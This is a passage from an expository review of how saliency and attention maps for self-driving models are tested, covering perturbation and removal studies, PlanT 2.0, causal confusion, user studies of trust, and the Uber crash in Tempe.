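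Widening the regions makes the test easier to pass because they then cover more of the image. The team widened them because cells in the deeper layers take input from larger patches of the image, and they chose the amount by trial. The later version of PilotNet used images 209 pixels wide. At that size, a one-pixel line would become a 61-pixel band, or 29 per cent of the width, and two lane lines could cover more than half of the image.

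Anything close to a highlighted line therefore moves with it. Take the earlier fence-following network, s = 0.1ℓ + 0.9f, and suppose a map highlights only the lane line (ℓ), with the fence (f) 20 pixels away. Moving the line alone by 10 pixels changes s by 1. Widening the highlighted region by 30 pixels brings in the fence, so moving that region by 10 pixels changes s by 10, the same as moving the whole image. Moving the rest of the image does not change s. The map passes the test perfectly, even though it does not highlight the fence, which accounts for nine tenths of the steering.

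The altered images are also unnatural. Lines break off where a shifted region meets the background, and PilotNet never trained on such pictures, so the seams could have caused part of the change in steering. They probably weren't the main cause, because shifting the whole image leaves no seams inside it and changed the steering by a similar amount. A bigger problem is that the test didn't compare the saliency maps with other maps. Regions from an ordinary edge detector would also include the lane lines and, after widening, might have done as well. The median also hides exceptions, since it would hardly have changed if PilotNet had steered by something in the background in 40 of the 200 images.

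Shifting the highlighted objects one at a time would be more informative. In the earlier example of two networks with identical VisualBackProp maps, moving only the shadow would change one network's steering but not the other's.

### Masking attention regions

Kim and Canny tested each bright patch of their attention maps separately. Their software scatters 500 random points over the maps of several consecutive frames, more densely where attention is high, and groups points that are close together in space and time. It outlines each group, sets the pixels inside the outline to zero and runs the network again. If the steering prediction doesn't get worse, the software deletes that patch from the map.

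This step discarded 62 per cent of the patches in seven hours of driving from Comma.ai and 58 per cent in an hour of highway driving from a Hyundai research centre at Berkeley. Most of the bright patches therefore made no difference that the test could detect, even though the network's attention weights directly scale the image content that reaches the steering layers.

The true share of patches without influence could be higher or lower than 62 per cent. The test measures whether masking a patch reduces accuracy, not whether it changes the steering. If the driver steered 5 degrees, the network predicts 7, and masking a patch changes the prediction to 3, the error is 2 degrees both times, so the test would discard a patch that had moved the steering by 4 degrees. It would also discard both lane edges if either one were enough to steer by. On the other hand, a black hole in a grey road may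 resemble a dark car, and the network might react to the hole rather than to the loss of what was there.

Masking the bright patches also can't reveal a cause that the attention map missed. *Attentional Bottleneck* (Kim and Bansal, 2020) reports apparent examples of such missed causes from Waymo, the self-driving company. The model receives a top-down drawing of the scene, with separate layers for the road, the traffic lights and other road users. It compresses everything it selects by attention into one short list of numbers, which discourages it from attending to the whole drawing. Its attention maps are much sparser than ordinary ones, and it plans slightly more accurate paths than the original model.

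When Kim and Bansal deleted the vehicles ahead, attention moved to a stop sign. When they turned a red light green, attention moved to the vehicles ahead. These shifts look sensible, but the experiment measured changes in the attention map, not in the planned path. In other scenes, attention was low on the oncoming lanes at an intersection, where a driver should look both ways before turning.

Kim and Bansal acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model neglected the lanes that are dark in the attention map or used them without the map showing it. An engineer would need to know this to decide whether to improve the driving model or the map. Adding an oncoming car to the scene and checking whether the planned path changes would help to distinguish the two faults. A lane can influence the path even when it is dark in the map, because the road layout reaches the path planner through a second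 branch that bypasses the map.

### Masking parts of six camera images

Masking tests can also cover thousands of images automatically. In *Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps*, Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein (2023) tested a transformer that locates road users in three dimensions from six cameras. They replaced a growing share of the pixels with the image's average colour and recorded the nuScenes detection score, which combines how many objects the detector finds with how accurately it places them. One test removed the pixels with the highest saliency first, and the other removed those with the lowest first, much as attention-based token pruning removes the lowest-scoring regions. If the saliency map is accurate, the score should drop quickly in the first test and stay high for as long as possible in the second. The table gives the area under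 each curve.

| Saliency map | Highest removed first (lower is better) | Lowest removed first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 18.4 | 18.6 |
| Attention, maximum over layers | 8.9 | 34.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9.9 | 33.2 |
| Gradient Rollout | 11.1 | 32.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 11.2 | 32.8 |
| Attention, mean over layers | 11.4 | 33.4 |

All five methods did far better than random scores. Beemelmanns and colleagues conclude that a good map has to combine attention from several layers. Their results support taking the maximum across layers, but averaging the layers did slightly worse than using the last layer alone in the first test.

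Random scores are easy to beat because they scatter grey pixels over every object from the start. Plain boxes around the detected objects would be a harder comparison, since covering a car stops a detector from finding it. The maps also include only objects that the detector reported with enough confidence, so a pedestrian it missed may be dark on the map. Finally, the test measures detection, which counts every parked car, while a driving model should react to only a few of the objects around it.

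### Removing one object at a time

The largest test of attention on a driving model's own output is *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, November 2026). It used the driving model PlanT 2.0 (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) and more than 80,000 scenes from the CARLA simulator, with traffic controlled by a second simulator, SUMO.

PlanT 2.0 is a transformer that takes a list of surrounding objects instead of camera images. Each object has a class, position, heading and size. The model also receives a drawing of the road, the speed limit and the route. It outputs eight points that give the car's position at quarter-second intervals, and 20 points a metre apart that describe its path. The third and fourth timed points determine the planned speed, and the path points determine the steering. An engineer can delete a car from the list and run the model again without leaving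 a hole or seam in an image.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did this for every object in every scene. Let Δv be the change in planned speed after removing object o, and let ADE be the average distance between corresponding points on the two planned paths. The object's relevance is

$$R_o=\max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\text{ m/s}},\;\frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\text{ m}}\right)$$

and the object counts as relevant if R is above 1. The two divisors are noise floors. PlanT 2.0's output changes somewhat when the same objects arrive in a different order, which has nothing to do with the road. The researchers measured these variations and set each floor at their 99th percentile.

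Suppose removing a slow car raises the planned speed from 5 to 9 metres per second and moves the path by 0.3 metres. The two ratios are 2 and 0.2, so R is 2 and the car is relevant. If a pedestrian near the kerb makes the model slow from 8 to 6.5 metres per second and move over by 0.6 metres, the ratios are 0.75 and 0.4. The pedestrian then counts as irrelevant, although a passenger would notice the difference. The high floors guard against noise, but they also led the study to class some objects with a real, smaller influence as irrelevant.

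The study compared relevance with three attention scores, called Last, Sum and Rollout. Last averages the attention weights in the final layer. Sum adds the weights from all eight layers and all eight heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights within a layer. Rollout multiplies the layers' attention matrices together. Each score adds up the attention an object receives from the two points that set the speed and the 20 points that set the path.

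The software ranks the objects by score, from highest to lowest, and finds the first large drop. It divides each object's score by the next one's and stops at the first ratio above a threshold β. It then labels the higher-scoring object in that pair, and every object ranked above it, "relevant".

The Last method had the lowest recall and precision at every threshold. Sum found more of the relevant objects, while Rollout produced fewer false positives. The next table shows Sum at its best settings. Recall is the share of relevant objects the method found, and precision is the share of its labels that were right.

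| Measure (%) | Straight road, single-lane | Straight road, multi-lane | Intersection, single-lane | Intersection, multi-lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| Recall, two relevant objects | – | 48.6 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Precision, one labelled object | 27.9 | 25.1 | 52.0 | 50.9 |
| Precision, two labelled objects | 25.8 | 18.5 | 49.4 | 47.3 |

The recall figures use β = 1.1 and the precision figures use β = 2.0, so no single version of the method achieved both. No straight single-lane scene contained more than one relevant object.

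In one of the failures, two slow cars block both lanes and force the model to brake, but the Sum score picks out only the car in the model's own lane. In another, the highest score goes to a car directly ahead that is leaving an intersection, and the method misses a car crossing the model's path. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this focus on the car ahead may come from training, because PlanT 2.0 learned from a rule-based driver that sets its speed mainly by the object directly in front.

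### How the labels affect the scores

Recall was only about 48 per cent with two relevant objects, and much of the shortfall may come from the labelling rule rather than a failure of attention. Suppose four objects have scores of 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.09. The ratios between successive scores are 1.33, 3.0 and 1.11. With β = 2.0, the rule stops after labelling two objects, but with β = 1.1 it stops after one.

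At the threshold used for recall, a second object gets the label only if its score is within about 10 per cent of the first. If the rule labelled only one object per scene, recall with two relevant objects could not exceed 50 per cent, and the measured values are close to that limit. This would be expected if the top-ranked object was nearly always relevant and the rule usually labelled nothing else. In that case, the second relevant object may often have ranked second but scored too low to get the label. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez don't report how often the two highest-scoring objects were the two relevant ones, which would settle this.

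The low precision on straight roads is also partly due to which scenes were counted. The researchers limited only recall to scenes with at least one relevant object, so precision also counts scenes with none. If there is a car ahead in 100 scenes, but it is slow enough to affect the plan in only 28, a method that always labels that car as relevant has a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 28 per cent. A rule based on ratios doesn't use the total attention the objects receive, so it can't reliably recognise scenes in which nothing matters. Precision was about twice as high at intersections, where more of the traffic affects the plan, although the paper describes intersections as harder for attention.

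The total score also gives speed little weight. Only two of its 22 terms concern speed, whereas the relevance formula uses the larger of the effects on speed and path. On a straight single-lane road, other cars mostly affect speed. Separate attention scores for speed and path would have made the comparison fairer.

None of this justifies the ordinary use of attention maps as explanations. Someone who sees one car much brighter than the rest on a map will probably conclude that the model is reacting to it. On straight single-lane roads, that conclusion would have been wrong about 72 per cent of the time.

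### Causes that single removals miss

The reference Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used has a weakness they had described earlier in 2026. *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) describes a car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two others approach. Removing one of the approaching cars changes nothing, because the turning car still has to wait for the other. Both approaching cars therefore count as irrelevant, much as either of two lane edges does when each is sufficient on its own. The November study would treat attention to either approaching car as a false alarm.

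One solution is to start with an empty road and add one object at a time. This reveals both cars at the junction, but it can miss objects that affect the driving only in combination. The table compares the junction with a two-lane road on which slow car A is directly ahead and slow car B is beside it in the other lane.

| Scene | No other cars | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-junction | Turn | Wait | Wait | Wait |
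| Two-lane road | Keep speed | Change lane | Keep speed | Brake |

On the two-lane road, adding B to an empty scene has no effect, so B would seem irrelevant by the addition test. Removing B from the full scene lets the car change lanes instead of braking, so the removal test correctly shows that B matters. At the junction, only the addition test gives the right result. Testing all four combinations of the two objects avoids both mistakes, but ten objects would require 1,024 combinations.

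Lusvarghi and colleagues also trained a small model on their results from 10,000 scenes at one junction, using a conventional driving system called Autoware. The model predicts how far a given car would move the planned path, with a typical error of 0.5 metres, and takes 0.9 milliseconds per car. They ran it for many positions to map where another car would affect the plan. Such a map has a clear meaning, which an attention map lacks, but so far it covers only one junction and no pedestrians.

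The same paper shows that human judgement can differ from a measured effect. A car that stopped and gave way had no influence on the planned path. People labelling an earlier dataset had marked a car in that situation as important because it looked like a potential danger.

A removal test also measures only an object's present effect. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) separates objects that affect the car now from "dormant" ones, which have no effect yet but could gain one through a single move within half a second. One example is a pedestrian beside a crosswalk while the car has a green light. Deleting the pedestrian wouldn't change the current plan, so a filter that kept only objects with a measured effect would remove someone the car may soon have to brake for.

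Chembu and colleagues also described changes to recorded scenes in words and asked models to plan a new path. Most models either overreacted or stayed close to the path for the original scene. This tests whether a model can act on a described change, a different skill from reacting to a changed camera image.

Results for PlanT 2.0 may not carry over to pixel maps. Each of its input tokens represents a whole object, whereas a camera-based network has to find the objects first, and its map may highlight half a car or the road beside it. Attention may be an even poorer guide for camera-based networks, but the November study doesn't measure that, and it doesn't test VisualBackProp, Grad-CAM or gradients.

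### The favourable result from the original PlanT

Attention had done much better in a test of the first PlanT. *PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) used the model's attention weights to choose a single vehicle at each moment, and hid every other vehicle from a rule-based driver that controlled the car. If attention picked the wrong vehicle, the rule-based driver would crash into one of the hidden ones.

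The rule-based driver kept 96.8 per cent of its normal driving score with the vehicle chosen by PlanT's attention, but only 29.1 per cent with the nearest vehicle. The researchers also chose vehicles by deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the plan from PlanCNN, a convolutional planner, changed. With those vehicles, the driver kept 82.8 per cent of its score. In one example, PlanT's attention selected a more distant car that it would otherwise have hit, rather than two nearby cars that were driving away quickly. In another, it selected a car close behind instead of the relevant one.

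Lusvarghi and Gozalvez object that this test doesn't measure what affects PlanT's own output. It shows that PlanT's attention identifies vehicles a different driver needs to avoid, but PlanT could in principle attend to the right vehicle without that vehicle affecting its output.

The two results are nevertheless compatible. The rule-based driver in Renz and colleagues' test brakes for one vehicle at a time, so attention needs to find only that vehicle. The test could not reveal poor precision, because the driver drives on when it is given a harmless vehicle. It therefore measured something close to recall with a single relevant object, which the 2026 study also found to be high, at 85 to 98 per cent.

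### Causal confusion

An intervention can show that a model relies on a cue, but not whether the cue is a good reason to brake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the brake-light mistake mentioned earlier with a hypothetical model that copies a human driver from images that include the dashboard. The model treats the brake light on the dashboard as a reason to brake, although the light is a result of braking.

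Ordinary tests barely reveal the mistake. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times, for 20 frames each. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. A model that brakes whenever the light is on is wrong in the first frame of each braking and in the first frame after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98 per cent accurate. When the model drives by itself, the light is off at the start, so the model never brakes and the light never comes on.

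Giving a driving model more information can make it drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, which compared a model that received the car's past positions with one that did not. The model with the history predicted recorded driving better, but when the models drove, it averaged 6.5 collisions and the other averaged 3.4. The collision counts varied a lot, so the size of the difference is uncertain. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern of low error on recordings and poor driving.

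A faithful saliency map of the dashboard model would highlight the light, and an engineer would easily spot the problem. Other problems are harder to spot. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists the inertia problem, in which a model that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and the copycat problem, in which a model repeats its previous action. A speed reading is not part of the camera image, so a saliency map of the image cannot highlight it.

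De Haan and colleagues proposed finding the right cues by experiment. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and kept the inputs that led to good results. This took only tens of trials on simple control tasks and also worked on Atari games. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these settings were simplified and that the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves.

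Some researchers think the underlying problem is covariate shift, not confusion about causes. In covariate shift, a model's own errors lead it into situations missing from its training data. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* argues that the hazard remains whatever it is called, since most known cases have needed their own fix and none of these fixes has been shown to work on another case. The general remedy is to keep asking an expert what to do while the model drives, which is expensive.

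### Shortcuts in PlanT 2.0

PlanT 2.0 got a driving score of 92.4 on a set of short simulated routes, compared with 97.0 for the rule-based driver it had learned from. Gerstenecker and colleagues still found several shortcuts in the model by editing its input and watching how its plan changed. They had already left the car's own speed out of the input because, in early experiments, the causal confusion it created outweighed its benefits.

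One shortcut involves the car's orientation. The researchers placed the car behind an obstacle, with oncoming traffic that should have made it wait, and turned it step by step towards the other lane. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed in all four scenes they tested. The rule-based driver in the training data pulls out only when the road is clear, so a turned car nearly always meant a clear road. A saliency map that scores the surrounding objects cannot show this cue.

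PlanT 2.0 also learned to anticipate CARLA's scripted events. In one, a parked car pulls out in front of the model. The arrangement of parked cars is unique to this event, and the model slows down before anything has moved. But the simulator times the event by the model's speed, so early braking delays the event. Once the model is within about 6 metres of the parked car, it plans to drive on at 36 kilometres per hour and hits the car as it pulls out.

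Gerstenecker and colleagues expect camera-based models trained in CARLA to share many of these faults, since most come from the training data and the rule-based driver. They have not tested this, and some faults may be specific to the simulator.

The researchers' clearest example is a construction site. When they moved it from the car's lane to the opposite lane or the roadside, the model still swerved as if the site were in its way. When they left the warning sign in the lane but removed all the traffic cones behind it, the model drove straight at the sign. A saliency map that highlighted the cones would have looked sensible, because a good driver also reacts to cones. Removing a single cone would probably not have exposed the fault either, since the remaining cones could still trigger the swerve.

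## Studies of people who read saliency maps

Engineers, safety drivers and passengers may all look at the same saliency map, but they have different decisions to make. An engineer has to decide whether a model is fit for the road, a safety driver behind the wheel of a test car has to decide when to take over, and a passenger mostly decides how worried to be. Even a map that accurately shows what the model relied on is of little use if its reader draws the wrong conclusion from it.

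Trust, a person's confidence in a model, is easy to confuse with correct reliance, which means accepting the model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring correct reliance takes a task with known answers. A display that persuades people to accept every output raises trust without helping them catch errors.

### Accepting right and wrong predictions

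*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 950 online participants, covering Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and the Grad-CAM map for a network's prediction of its species. They were not given the species name, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

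Suppose such a network makes 100 predictions and 90 are correct. At those rates, a reader accepts about 65 of the correct predictions and 7 of the 10 wrong ones. About 91 per cent of the accepted predictions are correct, compared with 90 per cent of all predictions, so the reader's approval adds almost no evidence that a prediction is correct.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The acceptance rates are certainly high, but every participant had an explanation, so the study can't show how much of the trust came from the maps. (Without species names, a group with no map would have had nothing to go on.)

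In a second task, participants saw four possible predictions, each with its own map, and picked the correct one. They succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time when the network was right and 26.4 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When asked which prediction the network had chosen, they scored 69.2 per cent when it was right and 53.6 per cent when it was wrong. So when the network was wrong, people could often identify its choice but did little better than chance at finding the right answer. This makes sense because a Grad-CAM map describes the network and contains no separate evidence about the bird.

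*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of HIVE's questions, partly because people's ratings vary widely when they have to score vague concepts. The criticism mainly concerns networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples, and it applies less to a simple choice among four options.

Participants also said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. The average was 6.2 per cent for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 per cent for high-risk uses, such as driving. They valued explanations more for high-risk uses even though the explanations had barely helped them detect errors.

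### Predicting what a model will do

A reader who understands a model should be able to predict its output on a new image without a map. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, applied this test to 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Most groups saw saliency maps with the study images. One group saw no maps, and another saw a control map computed from the image alone.

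In the first of three tasks, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished the leaves of two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. In the third, it classified two species of fox that it often confused. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round.

| Map shown during study | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
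|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Control map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Grad-CAM's gain of 21 points on the first task is large for 15 study images. The control map shows that the gain didn't come merely from having something extra to look at. SmoothGrad helped significantly on the first and second tasks. No method helped significantly with the foxes.

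Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which parts of an image influence a model's output, but not which properties of those parts matter. A map can show whether a model relies on a wolf or the snow around it, because the two are in different places. But if a map highlights the ears in images of two fox species, the reader still doesn't know which property of the ears matters. Consistent with this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Maps of driving models have the same limitation. A map may highlight a traffic light equally strongly whether the model responds to the light's colour or only to its presence.

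The study also scored the maps for faithfulness by deleting the highlighted pixels and measuring the effect on the model. Some of the methods with the best scores were among the least useful to people. The study tested only six methods, too few to establish a general rule, but a good faithfulness score evidently doesn't guarantee that readers will learn anything from the map.

### Finding a planted fault

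In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the predicted breeds and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend the model for sale. One model was normal, another relied on the background of the photographs, a third was trained with wrong labels, and a fourth had its last layer reset to random weights. In a fifth condition, the model was shown breeds it had not been trained on.

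Testers who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the model that relied on the background a median of 2. Testers who saw integrated gradients gave both models a median of 3. Most testers of the model that relied on the background said the map didn't highlight what they had expected, so they had noticed the problem, but some still recommended it. Testers rejected the other faulty models more firmly, mostly because the predicted breeds were wrong.

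Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models from the maps. This seems a little harsh for the background fault, where the rating fell by two points with two of the three methods. But they report no group that worked without maps. The 2022 follow-up included such a group, and found that the maps made people only a little more cautious.

A driving model with a reset layer would soon steer the car out of its lane, so an engineer would notice the fault without a saliency map. The background fault is more like a model that steers by a fence, which works well on the training route. Engineers most need a map to find this second kind of fault, but the testers were undecided when they saw it.

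### Engineers and safety drivers have different tasks

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for still images. Forty-seven of them compared maps with no maps. Of these, 55 per cent reported a benefit, 70 per cent reported no effect and 30 per cent reported harm. The figures overlap because one study can report all three in different conditions, and they do not measure the size of the effects. Maps helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias or bug in the model.

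The review separates tasks about the AI from tasks about the image. Maps mostly helped with tasks about the AI when the AI was wrong, but they helped with tasks about the image only when the AI was right. Maps led doctors to diagnose disease in images of healthy patients, and chess players could miss important features that the map did not highlight.

Müller's results are fairly encouraging for engineers who audit a driving model, because their task is about the AI. They are discouraging for safety drivers, who have to notice pedestrians in the scene and need help most when the model is wrong. The results are only a rough guide for either group, because at least 62 per cent of the studies tested laypeople, about 6 per cent tested AI experts, and the review excluded video.

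In one of the studies Müller reviewed, well-placed maps led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was correct, so more plausible maps are not necessarily safer.

### Drivers facing silent failures

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, studied silent failures, in which a driver-assistance system misses a hazard and gives no warning. In a driving simulator, 48 people each faced six such failures. One group had no overlay. The other groups saw the road overlaid with boxes around detected objects, the car's planned path, or both. During a failure, the hazard had no box or the planned path ran through it. These displays are simpler than saliency maps, but the same question about trust and reliance applies to both.

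Compared with no display, showing the path raised drivers' trust in the system by 15.5 points and showing the path with boxes raised it by 20.8, even though the system had missed all six hazards. Answers on the trust scale ranged from 0 to 91. Boxes alone did not significantly raise trust, but they raised drivers' self-reported awareness of the situation by 0.6 points, from an average of around 5 on a scale that goes up to 7. The path alone did not significantly raise awareness, and adding it to the boxes removed most of the gain from the boxes.

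Drivers took over successfully in 85.5 per cent of the recorded events, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on their success. With only 12 drivers per display, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Drivers with greater awareness took over more successfully, so Wang and colleagues think displays may help indirectly.

Trust and reliance can also move in opposite directions. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes a study by Helldin and colleagues in which people who could see the system's uncertainty took control sooner and trusted the automation less. If the study had used only a trust questionnaire, the display would have looked like a failure.

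A saliency map would probably be harder for a driver to use than boxes around detected objects. A missing box means the system has not detected the pedestrian. If a pedestrian is dark in a saliency map, the model may have missed them, detected them but treated them as irrelevant, or used them in a way the map fails to show. Shleibik, Sinclair and Haring (2025), in *Saliency-Based Attention Shifting*, propose a more modest use, in which a map helps choose where windscreen cues should direct a distracted driver's eyes. They have not yet built a prototype or tested the idea on drivers.

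### A shift to the left as proof of adaptation

Researchers sometimes use saliency maps as evidence that a training method has worked. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) adapted PilotNet from American roads to Australian ones, where cars drive on the left. They trained some versions on mirrored American images and fine-tuned some on Australian highway driving. They then used integrated gradients to measure how much saliency fell to the left of the lane, inside it and to its right.

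| Training | Mean squared steering error | Left (%) | Centre (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 343.59 | 25.3 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| Mirrored American | 930.03 | 74.97 | 21 | 4.42 |
| American, then Australian | 4.17 | 41.16 | 48.46 | 10.3 |
| Mirrored American, then Australian | 3.51 | 53.35 | 27 | 19.2 |

Mehraban and colleagues interpret the leftward shift in the best model's saliency as adaptation to left-hand driving. But the model with by far the most saliency on the left steered worst, and the same was true when they repeated the experiment with another network, ResNet. They suggest that this model overcompensated. That may be true, but then only the steering error distinguishes a successful shift, with 53 per cent of saliency on the left, from an excessive one, with 75 per cent. The steering results show that fine-tuning worked, and the maps add little to that evidence.

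They also recomputed the shares after masking out the sky, trees and surrounding objects. Saliency still shifted to the left, which they took as confirmation that the background was not responsible. But the background could still have caused the shift, because the mask removed it from the map and not from the network's input. A better test would move the left lane line in Australian frames and check whether the adapted model's steering changes more than the original model's.

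### Agreement with human gaze as a score

Karim, Li and Qin (2020), in *Towards explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) for early anticipation of traffic accidents*, trained a network to predict crashes from dashcam video and compared its Grad-CAM maps with human gaze. Twelve volunteers watched 100 five-second clips, half of which contained a crash, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The main score, normalised scanpath saliency, is

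$$\mathrm{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in F}\frac{S_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where S is the saliency map, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and F is the set of N pixels that people looked at. If a map has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and people looked at two pixels with scores of 0.8 and 0.5, the NSS is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. A map unrelated to gaze scores about 0.

Grad-CAM scored 1.23 on the crash clips and 0.50 on the others. Karim and colleagues conclude that its maps explain the network's decisions well and help users trust it, though they did not measure anyone's trust. They acknowledge that gaze is an imperfect reference.

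The more basic problem is that NSS is calculated without the network's output. It compares a map with human gaze, so it measures plausibility. A program trained to predict gaze, like those that produced the maps used earlier to filter camera images, would probably score higher than Grad-CAM even though it has no connection to the crash network. A faithful map of a network that relied on something people ignore would score badly.

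This network may partly recognise crash footage by some general property, such as picture quality. At the setting that caught 80 per cent of crashes, its alarms came on average 4.5 seconds before the crash. That is about half a second into a five-second clip, often before much danger could have been visible. A high gaze score can't rule this explanation out. Running the network again with both kinds of clip at the same picture quality would test it.

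More plausible saliency maps are sometimes also more faithful. In *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adjusted saliency methods to make their maps more like human attention. This made the maps less faithful for networks that classify photographs, but more faithful for networks that detect vehicles and people in driving images. The improvement probably occurred because a person and a detector searching for cars both have to use the cars. Liu and colleagues could tell the two cases apart only because they also deleted and inserted parts of the images and measured how the networks responded.

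### Maps as a source of hypotheses

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that researchers often declare feature-attribution methods, the family that includes saliency maps, successful after looking at a few examples, and that the methods perform poorly in more demanding tests. In one such test, he and his colleagues used image classifiers with a planted fault, so that a small pattern, called a trigger, makes them give a chosen wrong answer. They compared the maps from 16 methods with a correct map that marks only the trigger. Most methods usually did better than an edge detector, but only one consistently did better than a blank map.

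A saliency map can show the trigger clearly and still have a higher error than a blank map. If the trigger covers 2 per cent of the image, a blank map has an average error of 0.02 per pixel. A map that marks the trigger perfectly but gives every other pixel a score of 0.03 has an average error of 0.98 × 0.03, or about 0.029, although anyone looking at it would find the trigger at once. Casper notes that a map can be informative without beating the blank one.

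Casper's main objection, which doesn't depend on this test, is that a saliency map describes how a model treats one input, so it is little guide to how the model treats very different ones. He argues that an engineer could learn as much by looking at test images alongside the model's outputs, and he knew of no paper that had compared the two approaches. The husky and wolf experiment comes close to such a comparison. The Grad-CAM group did much better than the group that had only the images and the model's answers, but both groups had just 15 images to study. An engineer with thousands could sort them by background and might well discover the role of snow without a map.

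The best reply to Casper is that a map can suggest what to test. Müller cites interviews in which AI developers described using maps to form and check hypotheses about what a model relies on. In the one clear success Casper grants, people similarly used attributions to find inputs that fooled a language classifier, though this took a lot of human effort. If a driving model's map highlights a fence, an engineer can move the fence in a simulator and measure how the steering changes. A misleading map then wastes a few simulator runs, because the engineer draws conclusions from the steering rather than the map.

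Even this use has risks, as the interviews suggest that developers may stop searching once a few maps seem to show a problem. If engineers test only the bright regions, they will miss any cause in a dark region, so they should also change some dark regions chosen at random.

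## Road vehicles, accident investigations and safety standards

A monitor in NVIDIA's PilotNet test car displayed live saliency maps. The top of the screen showed the front camera's image, with a green rectangle around the part that went into the network, and the bottom showed the salient regions. The car's onboard computer, an NVIDIA DRIVE PX 2, calculated the maps. Bojarski and colleagues wanted the maps to help them improve the system and to create trust that it was using the right cues.

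The green rectangle was probably the more dependable part of the display. If a cyclist was outside it, the network had no information about the cyclist from that frame. A dark patch in the saliency map doesn't support such a firm conclusion. The map also played no part in the steering.

Using a saliency map as a filter in a production car would be a much bigger step. The carmaker XPENG's announcement about discarding image tokens comes closer, but the research behind it used recorded city driving, so it doesn't show whether the cars XPENG sells discard any part of the image. Neither case is evidence that a commercial car relies on a saliency mask.

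### The Tempe crash

After a crash, investigators need to know what the car's system detected and how it responded. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the automated system's own records to work out what it had done.

The vehicle, a modified Volvo SUV, had a lidar unit (which measures distance with laser light), eight radars and eleven cameras. Software combined their data, classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", and predicted its path. Uber played back the recorded data for the investigators, who built this timeline:

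| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along that lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the SUV |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
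| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system detected the woman early and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions. If she was walking at 1.4 metres per second, she was 5.9 metres from the point of impact 4.2 seconds before the crash. Two positions a second apart would have been enough to predict that she would reach that point at the same time as the SUV. With only one position, the software could not calculate her speed and predicted that she would stay where she was.

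Even when a classification lasted long enough for the software to build up a new history, the software predicted that she would travel along the road instead of across it, because it expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane.

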